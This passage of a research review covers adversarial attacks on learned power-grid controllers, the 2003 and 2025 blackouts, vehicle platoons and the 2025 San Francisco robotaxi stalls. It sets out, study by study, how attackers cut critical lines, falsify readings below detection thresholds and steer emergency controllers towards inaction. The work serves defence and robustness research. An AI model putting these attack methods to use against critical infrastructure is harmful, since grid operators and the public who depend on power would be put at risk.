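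### How much of the failure is the agent's?

An attacker who can open the circuit breakers on high-voltage lines can do great harm even if the grid agent makes no mistakes. Random line cuts help separate this harm from harm caused by the agent's mistakes, because they are chosen without regard to the agent's policy. Random cuts reduced the KAIST agent's survival time from 738 steps to 55, and the learned attacker reduced it by only another 20. The choice of line mattered much more for the PARL agent, which survived 104 steps under random cuts and 7 under learned ones.

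Attacks also transferred between agents. In a separate set of tests, an attacker trained against the KAIST agent cut the survival time of the NANYANG agent, which had finished third in the same competition, from 451 steps to 98. An attacker trained against the NANYANG agent itself cut it only to 186. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent's code secret is not a sufficient defence, and that the attacker had learned which power lines are critical rather than exploiting weaknesses specific to one agent.

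This second conclusion also makes the agents seem less at fault, because if losing a particular line causes every agent to fail, the weakness may lie partly in the grid. Pan and colleagues didn't test a human operator or a conventional program under the same cuts, so their experiment can't show whether either would have done better.

Their defence gives a partial answer. They trained the KAIST agent normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 while a fixed copy of the learned attacker cut lines. They trained other versions of the agent against random cuts instead. The table again shows average steps before a blackout, but from separate evaluations, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above.

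| Lines cut during extra training | No cuts in test | Random cuts | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| At random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| At random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| By the learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

The hardened agent had the same grid and the same possible actions as the ordinary one, but it survived 333 steps under the learned attack instead of 46. Many of the early blackouts were therefore avoidable and resulted from the original agent's choices. Training against random cuts gave no protection from the learned attacker, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. In one recorded case, both agents lost the same line. The hardened agent spread the load better at the next step, while the ordinary agent left another line overloaded and the grid became unstable within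 half an hour.

The grid controlled by the hardened agent still blacked out after less than 28 hours on average, out of a possible 72. No experiment shows whether a better agent could have kept it running longer or whether the grid couldn't withstand so many cuts.

Pan and colleagues trained the agent against a fixed attacker but didn't then train a new attacker against the hardened agent. They left alternating rounds of attack and defence to future work, citing evidence from Gleave and colleagues that such training converges slowly and doesn't make agents more robust. The hardened agent did get much better at surviving random cuts, so it had learned more than how to counter one attacker. A new attacker would also have few new targets, because it could choose from only about ten lines. But it could still find a more damaging time to attack, so 333 steps is probably an optimistic estimate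 of survival against an attacker that adapts.

### Practice helps, but agents may not prepare

In the 2020 competition's robustness track, agents faced a simpler opponent, which its designers at RTE described in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2021). Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. It chose each line with probability proportional to $\rho_i/\alpha_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the line's current load as a fraction of its limit and $\alpha_i$ is its average load. A line that usually runs at 40 per cent of its limit but has reached 60 is therefore one and a half times as likely to be cut as a line running at its usual 80. The opponent favours lines carrying more than their usual load without always attacking the same few, and it needs no information about the agent.

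Omnes and colleagues ran several agents in this competition and in the earlier one, which had no opponent. The scores use the L2RPN scale, on which an agent that does nothing gets 0.

| Agent | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet (prepared for the opponent) | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen (prepared) | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang (prepared) | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 (from the earlier competition) | 58.21 | 19.10 |
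| Baseline that reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent from the earlier competition lost two-thirds of its score, while two of the prepared agents lost less than a fifth. This suggests that practice helps, but Omnes and colleagues compared them with only one strong unprepared agent. The prepared agents also scored higher without an opponent, so they may simply have been better. The simple baseline lost more than half its score, so line cuts don't hurt only learned controllers.

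The researchers then tested whether the agents were ready for a failure before it happened, as the N-1 rule requires. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether any other line would overload before the agent could respond. Only rl_agnet clearly beat the reconnecting baseline. The other two prepared agents only about matched it, despite their much higher competition scores. Omnes and colleagues think that these agents relied on repairing the damage after a line was lost. An agent with a high score may therefore still keep the grid one failure away from an overload, which gives an attacker an easy opening.

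Newer agents have faced similar tests. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) used the 2020 opponent to compare rule-based and learned agents. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) tested its agents against an opponent that acts repeatedly. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed in its own experiments on the 14-substation grid that agents still struggle in adversarial settings.

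### The same false readings for a conventional controller

An attacker who falsifies readings doesn't have to touch a circuit breaker. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), the attacker doesn't know the policy's parameters either. It can observe the state of the grid, send inputs to the policy and see the outputs. It estimates the gradient by raising and lowering one reading at a time:

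$$\hat g_i\approx\frac{L(s+h e_i)-L(s-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $L$ is the attacker's goal, $h$ is a small number, and $e_i$ changes only reading $i$. A policy with 100 readings needs 200 such trials for one estimate. PGD then uses the estimates in place of the true gradient. It uses only their signs, so they don't have to be very accurate. The calculation took less than half a second per step, which is fast enough to attack a grid agent that decides every five minutes.

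The researchers tested this on voltage regulation, in which a controller sets the output of generators, inverters and batteries. The reward subtracts points for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside the limits, so the best possible score is zero. Two of the three controllers had learned with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C. The third used model predictive control, a conventional method that solves an optimisation problem at each step using approximate equations for the grid. The attacker could change the readings by up to 5 per cent on a normalised scale. The two test grids had 6 and 39 buses, or nodes.

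| Grid | Controller | No attack | Random noise | Chosen false readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus | Conventional | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6-bus | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6-bus | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39-bus | Conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39-bus | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39-bus | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the 39-bus grid, A2C and the conventional controller performed almost equally well without an attack, which makes them the most useful pair to compare. Deliberately chosen false readings lowered A2C's score by 6.79 points and the conventional controller's by 1.03. This is the most direct evidence here that learned policies are more sensitive than conventional controllers to small false readings, as the left-turn example in the driving studies suggested they might be.

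This evidence comes from one study, and the results vary widely. The standard deviation for PPO under attack on the 39-bus grid was 12.5, and that agent unexpectedly did better with random noise than without it. The conventional controller also had an approximate model of the true grid, which a real operator may lack. The comparison is fair only if the attacker tailored the false readings to each controller.

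A second attack tried to overload a particular line on the 6-bus grid. The PPO agent charged a battery when demand was at its peak, and the line was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours. The conventional controller kept a larger margin below the line's limit.

Chen, Arnold and colleagues also attacked an L2RPN agent that they had trained with a form of deep Q-learning. Its average survival fell from 17.87 steps to 4.86. The agent performed poorly even without an attack, since 17.87 steps is about an hour and a half, whereas Zetto and colleagues' do-nothing agent lasted 847 steps on the 14-substation grid. The reported standard deviations are also odd. With random noise, the average was 14.41 steps and the standard deviation was 495.1, which is impossible for 200 runs because no run can have a negative length. This part of the study is weak evidence about good topology agents, though it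 does suggest how false readings can mislead one. The agent gave its best few actions nearly equal values, so a small change in the readings could alter its choice.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, used the same gradient estimates to attack a newer type of agent, which is pre-trained and relieves overloaded lines in Grid2Op. They allowed changes of up to 10 per cent because Zheng and colleagues had found that state estimation, the calculation operators use to reconcile their measurements, can't detect smaller ones. They also trained an attacker to choose when to interfere, and simulated ordinary faults such as missing measurements. The tests revealed vulnerabilities in the agent, but they intend it only to recommend actions to a human dispatcher, who can reject a bad one.

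### Stopping an emergency controller from acting

When a fault leaves voltage dangerously low, a controller may have to disconnect some customers quickly to save the rest of the grid. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) describes attacks on learned controllers for this task on the 39-bus system. The controllers observe recent voltages at four buses and the remaining load at three, and decide how much of that load to disconnect. Voltage must return to 0.95 per unit within four seconds after the fault clears.

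An attack that merely pushes the controller away from its best action might make it disconnect more customers than necessary. That would be costly, but the voltage would still recover. Wan and colleagues therefore chose a specific target, $a_{\text{nls}}$, which means disconnecting nobody. One version of the attack looks for the perturbation that brings the controller's action as close as possible to this target:

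$$\min_{\delta}\ \left\|\pi_\theta(s_t+\delta)-a_{\text{nls}}\right\|_1$$

The researchers tried this with FGSM, two multi-step versions of it, and two JSMA methods, which concentrate on the most influential readings, and compared these attacks with untargeted versions. The victim agent was trained with SAC, and the attacker knew its parameters. The table shows the poor-recovery ratio, which is the share of time that voltage stayed below the required recovery curve. The last two columns show results with two defences.

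| Attack | No defence | Padding | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Untargeted (all five methods) | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.007–0.008 |
| Targeted FGSM | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.143 |
| Targeted, several steps | 0.394 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Targeted, several steps with momentum | 0.369 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Targeted JSMA | 0.362 | 0.082 | 0.176 |
| Targeted JSMA with momentum | 0.361 | 0.083 | 0.177 |

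Untargeted attacks hardly affected recovery, but they made the controller's normally negative reward two to four times as negative, presumably because the controller disconnected customers needlessly. Targeted attacks that steered the same controller towards inaction raised the poor-recovery ratio to as much as 0.394. An engineer who tried only untargeted attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that the grid was safe.

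It is unclear how large the changes to the readings were. Wan and colleagues report an average modification of 0.06, measured with a norm that usually adds up the changes to all the readings. If 0.06 is instead the typical change to each voltage, it is nearly a third of the permitted voltage band, and an operator might well notice it.

The attacks also worked without knowledge of the target's parameters. False readings calculated to attack the SAC controller raised the poor-recovery ratio by about 15 percentage points on average for a PPO controller and 27 for a deep Q-network. The Q-network may be an easier target because at each bus it can only disconnect 20 per cent of the load or do nothing, but the experiment didn't isolate this factor.

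Both defences use the controller's recent observations. An attacker usually changes the latest observation most, because it has the greatest influence on the action. Earlier observations should be similar to the true current one, because the controller takes measurements so often. The first defence, padding, replaces the latest observation with the recent one that differs most from it. The second swaps the two. In the table, padding cuts the average ratio for targeted attacks from 0.35 to 0.09, and swapping cuts it to 0.13. Neither affects recovery when there is no attack, although the reward falls slightly.

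Both defences were tested only against an attacker who didn't know about them, which is a serious weakness. An attacker who did know could spread the changes evenly over all the recent observations, so that replacing the latest one would achieve little. Wan and colleagues argue that spreading them would make the attack less effective, but they didn't test this. They also didn't attack a conventional relay, which disconnects customers whenever voltage falls below a set level. False readings above that level would stop a relay from acting too.

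### A battery that charges at the wrong time

Learned controllers can also manage electricity use inside buildings. In a load-altering attack, an attacker who controls enough consumption could strain the grid. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a small version of this attack with one home battery in the CityLearn simulator, using weather and electricity data measured in California.

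Consumption is given here as a fraction of what the building would use without a controller. A PPO agent that chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging reduced it to 0.88. Simple untargeted attacks changed about 99 per cent of the agent's actions but raised consumption only to between 0.91 and 0.93, because charging slightly more or less than intended makes little difference. An attack that steered the agent toward the worst action at every step raised consumption to 3.27, but it also altered temperature readings by several degrees each time, so anyone checking the data would have noticed.

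Broda-Milian and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method makes the agent do the opposite of what it intended, without specifying how much it should charge or discharge. If the agent would have chosen action $y$, the attack reduces

$$z_y-\max_{i\in G}z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for action $i$, and $G$ contains all the actions in the opposite direction. The attacker can therefore use whichever opposite action needs the smallest change to the readings. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, this attack reversed 95.7 per cent of the decisions of an SAC agent, which can choose any rate of charging. A standard attack reversed 27 per cent. Consumption rose to 1.24, so the battery was worse than having no controller at all.

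The researchers then reduced the budget to about 0.03, at which a statistical test couldn't distinguish the false readings from real ones. The attack still added nearly 10 per cent to the SAC agent's consumption, but only about 3 per cent to that of the PPO agent with 20 actions. A PPO agent with continuous actions was about as vulnerable as the SAC agent, so the limited set of actions seems to have protected the first PPO agent. Limiting the actions doesn't always help, since the load-shedding Q-network did badly with only two choices per bus.

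The test missed the false readings when the researchers compared them as a group with the true ones. It detected them when the researchers compared the changes from one reading to the next, because real temperatures rarely jump from hour to hour and the attack doesn't keep successive false readings consistent. A defender wouldn't have the true readings for this comparison, though.

An attacker without the policy's parameters could record the agent's readings and actions, train an imitation of the agent, and design the attack against the imitation. To erase the savings of the PPO agent with 20 actions, this attacker needed a perturbation budget of about 0.13, more than four times the level at which the changes become detectable. For the SAC agent, a budget of about 0.06 was enough.

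Training against a learned attacker reduced the damage from every attack, but the resulting agent used more electricity in normal operation, and under some attacks it still consumed more than an ordinary agent did. Broda-Milian and colleagues don't recommend this training for a home battery, though they think it might be worthwhile for a large storage plant. One house can't destabilise a grid, so a real load-altering attack would require control of many buildings or a very large consumer. The study didn't simulate the grid's response.

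### When only the attacker learns

A learning attacker can exploit voltage controllers that are not themselves learned. *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues, 2022) simulated a regional grid in which solar plants, a type of distributed energy resource (DER), help regulate voltage. The plants supply reactive power to raise the local voltage and absorb it to lower the voltage. Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work.

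The attacker controlled the plants at three buses. Controllers at six others followed a fixed rule:

$$q(t+1)=\left[q(t)-D\left(V(t)-1\right)\right]^+$$

where $q$ is the reactive power a plant supplies, $V$ is the voltage in per-unit, and $D$ determines how strongly the plant responds. The brackets keep the result within the plant's limits. If voltage is above 1, the plant supplies less reactive power at the next step.

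An attacker can exploit the delay in an honest plant's response. For example, an attacker might be able to move the voltage by 0.06 in either direction, while an honest plant cancels each change one step later. The attacker first raises the voltage from 1.00 to 1.06. The honest plant then pushes it down by 0.06, but by then the attacker is pushing it down too, and the voltage falls to 0.88. Both then reverse, and the voltage rises to 1.12. The attacker alone could only have moved the voltage between 0.94 and 1.06, which is within the permitted band, so the honest plant's correction doubles the swing. An earlier analysis by Ju and Lin had found that an attacker could do almost twice the damage that its own plants allowed.

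In Veith and colleagues' first two scenarios, a scripted attacker alternated between supplying and absorbing as much reactive power as possible. The first had constant sunshine and no ordinary consumers. The second added realistic weather and consumption, and in July the voltage exceeded 1.25 per unit. After two or three swings, the simulator could no longer solve the power flows.

In the third scenario, the attacker learned with SAC. It observed only the voltage at its own plants and was rewarded for moving the average voltage away from 1. It had no information about the grid or the other controllers' rule, but it discovered the alternating attack and switched direction faster than the script had. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can help an attacker find a weakness in conventional controllers. It doesn't test whether learned voltage controllers would be more or less vulnerable.

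The simulation made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Veith and colleagues gave the solar plants unrealistically large outputs so that the effect would appear quickly. They left out the grid's inertia and the technical rules that limit how abruptly a plant may change the voltage. They acknowledge that a real operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation.

### Errors without an attacker

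The most recent study, *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026), tested a controller without an attacker. It used the layout of a real local network in northern Germany and simulated a future with many more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. The controller could observe and adjust equipment at only 10 per cent of the buses. A random forest classifier first decided whether any limit was being violated. If so, a learned policy reduced solar output or the power going to cars and heat pumps.

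With accurate data, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9 per cent. With measurement noise based on the manufacturer's stated accuracy, the reduction was 98.8 per cent. But when the properties of each line in the training model were wrong by a random amount, typically about 5 per cent, the reduction fell to 79.6 per cent. The classifier then missed 9.2 per cent of violations, compared with 0.3 per cent with accurate data.

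The result with noise is encouraging for everyday operation but, as with the Pong agents, doesn't show that the controller would withstand an attack. Hoppe and colleagues' two-stage design might also give an attacker a simpler target. The learned policy acts only if the classifier reports a violation, so an attacker who could make the classifier miss a violation would not need to attack the policy. Nobody has tested this on their system. The result with wrong grid data suggests that someone who could corrupt the network records used for training might also do lasting damage without altering live measurements.

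### Which results hold for newer agents

Most of these attacks date from before 2025, and they targeted older research agents on small simulated grids. Later researchers have tested newer agents against line cuts and against false readings in topology control. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses PGD attacks to train a more resistant voltage controller. These newer studies don't repeat the attacks on emergency load shedding or the home battery, or the experiment in which an attacker learned to make voltage oscillate.

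The table lists the main experiments. "Parameters" means the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's policy, and "queries" means the attacker could only send inputs and see the outputs.

| Study | Task | Grid | What changed | Attacker's knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Preventing blackouts | 36 substations | One line cut every 50 steps | Trained against the victim | Survival fell from 738 to 35 steps (KAIST) and 864 to 7 (PARL) |
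| Pan and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Trained against another agent | Survival fell from 451 to 98 steps (NANYANG) |
| Omnes and colleagues | Preventing blackouts | 36 substations | One line cut for four hours a day | Line loads only | Score fell from 58.21 to 19.10 (unprepared) and 71.21 to 61.05 (best prepared) |
| Chen, Arnold and colleagues | Voltage regulation | 39-bus | Readings, by up to 5% | Queries | Reward fell from −1.42 to −8.21 (A2C) and −1.41 to −2.44 (conventional) |
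| Chen, Arnold and colleagues | Topology control | L2RPN environment | Readings, by a limited amount | Queries | Survival fell from 17.87 to 4.86 steps |
| Wan and colleagues | Emergency load shedding | 39-bus | Voltage and load readings | Parameters | Poor-recovery ratio rose from 0.007 to as much as 0.394 |
| Wan and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Another controller's parameters | Ratio rose by about 15 points (PPO) and 27 (deep Q-network) |
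| Veith and colleagues | Voltage regulation by fixed rules | Regional test grid | Reactive power from plants at three buses | Local voltage only | The attacker learned to make voltage oscillate |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | Battery charging | One home | Readings, by amounts hard to detect | Parameters | Consumption rose by nearly 10% (SAC) and about 3% (PPO with 20 actions) |
| Hoppe and colleagues | Relieving overloads and low voltage | Real local network layout | Random noise or wrong grid data | No attacker | Violations fell by 98.8% with noise and 79.6% with wrong data |

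## How does a local error become a cascading failure?

In most runs where Pan and colleagues' learned attacker blacked out a simulated grid, it cut only one power line. Other lines then overloaded and disconnected. Engineers call this a cascading failure because each failure overloads the next component or gives it misleading information. Voltage problems can also cascade through a grid, and closely spaced cars can amplify a small disturbance as it passes from one car to the next.

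### Overload

Suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts (MW) into a city, 80 MW each, and each line has a limit of 100 MW. A storm brings down one line. The city still draws 240 MW, so the other two lines now carry 120 MW each. Both exceed their limit and disconnect, and the city loses power. If the lines had been carrying 190 MW in total, the remaining two would have carried 95 MW each and stayed connected.

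For $n$ equal lines that each have a limit of $c$, the N-1 rule allows a total flow $P$ only if

$$\frac{P}{n-1}\le c$$

Three lines with a limit of 100 MW each can therefore safely carry 200 MW between them. At 240 MW, the grid breaks the rule even though no line is overloaded yet. Real lines don't share power equally, so operators have to simulate each possible loss instead of using this simple formula.

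An overloaded line may last many minutes before it sags into something or its protection disconnects it. In that time, a controller must reduce the flow by 40 MW. It can do this by starting power stations inside the city or, failing that, by disconnecting some customers.

A manipulated agent does harm at this point by failing to cut the flow in time. If false readings show 95 MW on each surviving line, the agent has no reason to act. When one of those lines disconnects, the last line must carry all 240 MW, and the necessary cut grows from 40 MW to 140 MW.

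An attacker could also interfere before any line fails. If false readings led the agent to let the flow rise from 190 MW to 240 MW, nothing would overload and no alarm would sound. The attacker could then wait for a storm to bring down a line, which could cause an overload. Some agents may make the grid this vulnerable without an attack, since Omnes and colleagues found that high-scoring agents often left it one failure away from an overload.

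### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a cascade cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost load at 61,800 MW and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

A high-voltage line near Cleveland failed at 15:05, and two more had failed by 15:41. All three were within their normal ratings but had touched trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed. FirstEnergy's control-room computers had been failing since 14:14, including the software that raised alarms, so its operators didn't grasp how serious the situation was. By 15:46, the only way to prevent the blackout may have been to disconnect at least 1,500 to 2,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody did. That is at most about 4 per cent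 of what the region lost half an hour later.

The operators were in much the same position as an agent with false readings, although the cause was an ordinary software fault. They had the means and the time to reduce the flow, but lacked the information to know that they should.

At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star power line disconnected and cut the last high-capacity path into northern Ohio from the south-east. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

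Protective relays were the main reason for the sudden speed. A relay disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, and the commonest kind does this by calculating the line's apparent impedance,

$$Z=\frac{V}{I}$$

where $V$ is the voltage and $I$ the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so $Z$ falls. The further away the fault is, the less $Z$ falls. Each relay has several zones, and the widest, zone 3, covers faults well beyond the end of its own line. It waits a second or two so that relays closer to the fault can act first.

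A heavy overload can trigger a relay meant to detect faults. Suppose the relay disconnects a line when $Z$, the ratio of voltage to current, drops below half its normal value. If the voltage falls to 0.8 times normal while the current rises to 1.7 times normal, $Z$ falls to 0.47 times normal, and the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. The lost line's power then moves to neighbouring lines, whose currents rise and voltages fall.

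This happened to the Sammis-Star line. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines disconnected the same way, in some cases because operators in Michigan had set zone 2 relays to reach as far as zone 3 ones. All the relays worked as set. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the relays had greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but had not caused it. If the relays had not disconnected them, the lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes while they heated up. One smaller line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load. That delay might have given operators time to recognise the problem and disconnect some customers.

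North-east Ohio also had no automatic system for disconnecting customers when voltage fell. The investigators' modelling indicates that such a system might have acted by 16:09:06 and cut enough demand to reduce or even prevent the later overloads. Wan and colleagues' attack steered a learned load-shedding controller towards inaction, and a similar attack, if successful, would leave a region about as unprotected as north-east Ohio was.

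### Protection that makes the imbalance worse

The last part of the 2003 cascade went beyond simple overload. With its southern and western paths gone, the area around Detroit and Cleveland drew power the long way round Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. Relays on the route also misidentified this surge as a fault and disconnected more lines, which left the north-east as an electrical island with less generation than demand. Power stations then shut down to avoid damage, and each shutdown increased the shortage for the rest. Only areas that happened to have enough generation of their own, such as most of New England, kept their power.

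Protection can worsen a voltage problem in a similar way. Capacitors on the grid help hold up voltage by supplying reactive power, but the amount they supply is proportional to the square of the voltage. At 90 per cent of normal voltage, a capacitor provides only 81 per cent of its normal support, which lets the voltage fall further. If low voltage then causes equipment to disconnect, the decline can become uncontrollable, which is called voltage collapse. The Task Force found that voltages in Ohio were low but settled after each line was lost, so it does not consider the 2003 blackout a voltage collapse, although people often describe it as one.

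Rising voltage can also cause a cascade. For example, ten solar plants might each hold the voltage of a 400-kilovolt line down by 2 kilovolts and disconnect if it exceeds 440. If the line is at 439 when a fault removes one plant, the voltage rises to 441, the other nine disconnect, and the voltage ends up near 459. If the line had been at 435, losing one plant would have raised it only to 437, and the others would have stayed on.

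### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

A voltage surge of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage. (A later panel also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.)

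At 12:32:57, solar and wind plants in Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so the voltage rose with each loss. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco had opened. The three large disconnections totaled 2,010 MW, but the final loss was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication, which reports that restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

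Automatic load shedding started in both countries. It is designed for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance. It couldn't stop an overvoltage and may have contributed to one, because a lightly loaded line tends to have a higher voltage.

ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and not to any single cause. Several of them left the grid with too little means of holding its voltage down:

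- Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. A plant that absorbs 20 units at full output absorbs 10 at half output, so a quick reduction in generation pushed the voltage up.
- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect.
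- Operators had to switch shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

Some of the reactors were off because operators had disconnected them that morning to raise the voltage, which had dropped while power was oscillating across the European grid. The operators then damped the oscillations with measures that raised the voltage a little more, though still within limits. Each step was reasonable given the problem at hand, but together they brought the grid closer to the point where generators would disconnect.

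This matters for learned controllers because each such step looks correct on its own. An attacker who could influence a voltage controller might only have to keep the voltage near the top of its permitted range. An operator who checked just for limit violations would see none.

### Along a line of cars

A line of cars can amplify a disturbance even if every car is working properly. Suppose the leader briefly slows by 1 metre per second, and each follower slows by 1.1 times as much as the car in front of it. The tenth follower slows by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6 metres per second. If the factor is 0.9, the tenth follower slows by about 0.35 metres per second.

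A line has string stability if this factor is never above 1. Engineers check this by treating a disturbance as a mixture of oscillations, some quick and some slow, and requiring

$$\max_\omega |H(j\omega)|\le 1$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of an oscillation and $|H(j\omega)|$ is the size of a follower's oscillation divided by that of the car in front. (Some definitions require strictly less than 1.) The condition has to hold at every frequency. A controller might smooth out quick changes in speed and still amplify slow ones, and a hostile driver could then speed up and slow down at exactly the rate that grows.

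If each car amplifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, how far it travels before stopping a car depends on the speed of the traffic. In Wang and colleagues' simulated circle, where cars travelled at 3.8 metres per second, a disturbance of 1 metre per second would stop the fifteenth follower. At 25 metres per second, a motorway speed, it would stop the 34th.

A manipulated car can start a disturbance or amplify one that reaches it. Suppose one of the ten followers triples any slowdown that reaches it. If the other nine each have a factor of 0.9, the tenth car slows by about 1.2 metres per second, and any cars behind it slow by less and less. If the others have a factor of 1.1, the tenth slows by about 7.1 metres per second. String stability among the unaffected cars therefore limits the damage from one manipulated car, much as spare capacity on two power lines limits the damage from losing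 a third.

According to earlier work that van der Heijden and colleagues cite, cars that follow at a fixed distance can't be string stable using only their own sensors. They also need radio messages from the cars ahead, so jamming can make a stable line unstable.

String stability doesn't guarantee that cars won't collide, either. Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, point out that the usual proofs ignore the limits of real brakes. From 25 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 39 metres, while one that can brake at only 6 needs about 52. If the car with weaker brakes is behind and both brake as hard as possible, it needs a gap of at least 13 metres, even with no reaction time. That is longer than the gaps of around 5 to 10 metres that save the most fuel.

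Sugiyama and colleagues showed this amplification experimentally in the stop-and-go waves that form among human drivers. Attacks that destabilise platoons have been demonstrated mainly in simulation, and mostly on hand-designed controllers.

### Roads that depend on the grid

Traffic signals, electric car chargers and the mobile networks used by connected cars run on grid power, so a blackout can disrupt all of them at the same time.

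This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

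Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

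In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed around noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual number, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Its cars recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

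The sudden change at 5 pm resembles an overloaded queue. If the assistants could answer 20 requests a minute, they would keep up with 19 a minute, but at 25 the backlog would grow by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The waiting cars would also block other cars, which might then ask for help themselves. Waymo's actual capacity isn't public. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

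In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed from photographs that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than the shortage of assistants would explain. He also suggests that the cars may have lost contact with the assistants altogether, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

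The stops disrupted emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

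Some of the figures conflict. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while SFMTA counted at least four such incidents. SFCTA reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

Problems on the road can also affect the grid. The first fire crew sent to the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car in the way, and firefighters had to move it so that other units could get through. The city doesn't claim that this prolonged the outage, but a stopped car could delay the repair of the fault that had disabled the signals. Waymo's own facilities also lost power, so it began recalling cars at about 3 pm, before the backlog formed.

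Electric-vehicle charging could link roads and grids more directly, although the evidence here is only a calculation. 100,000 parked cars charging at 7 kW each would draw 700 MW, nearly as much as the plants in Badajoz were producing when they disconnected. A shared controller that stopped all the cars charging at once would remove that demand, which in Spain's situation would have pushed the voltage higher. Broda-Milian and colleagues' attack on a learned charging controller involved only one home battery.

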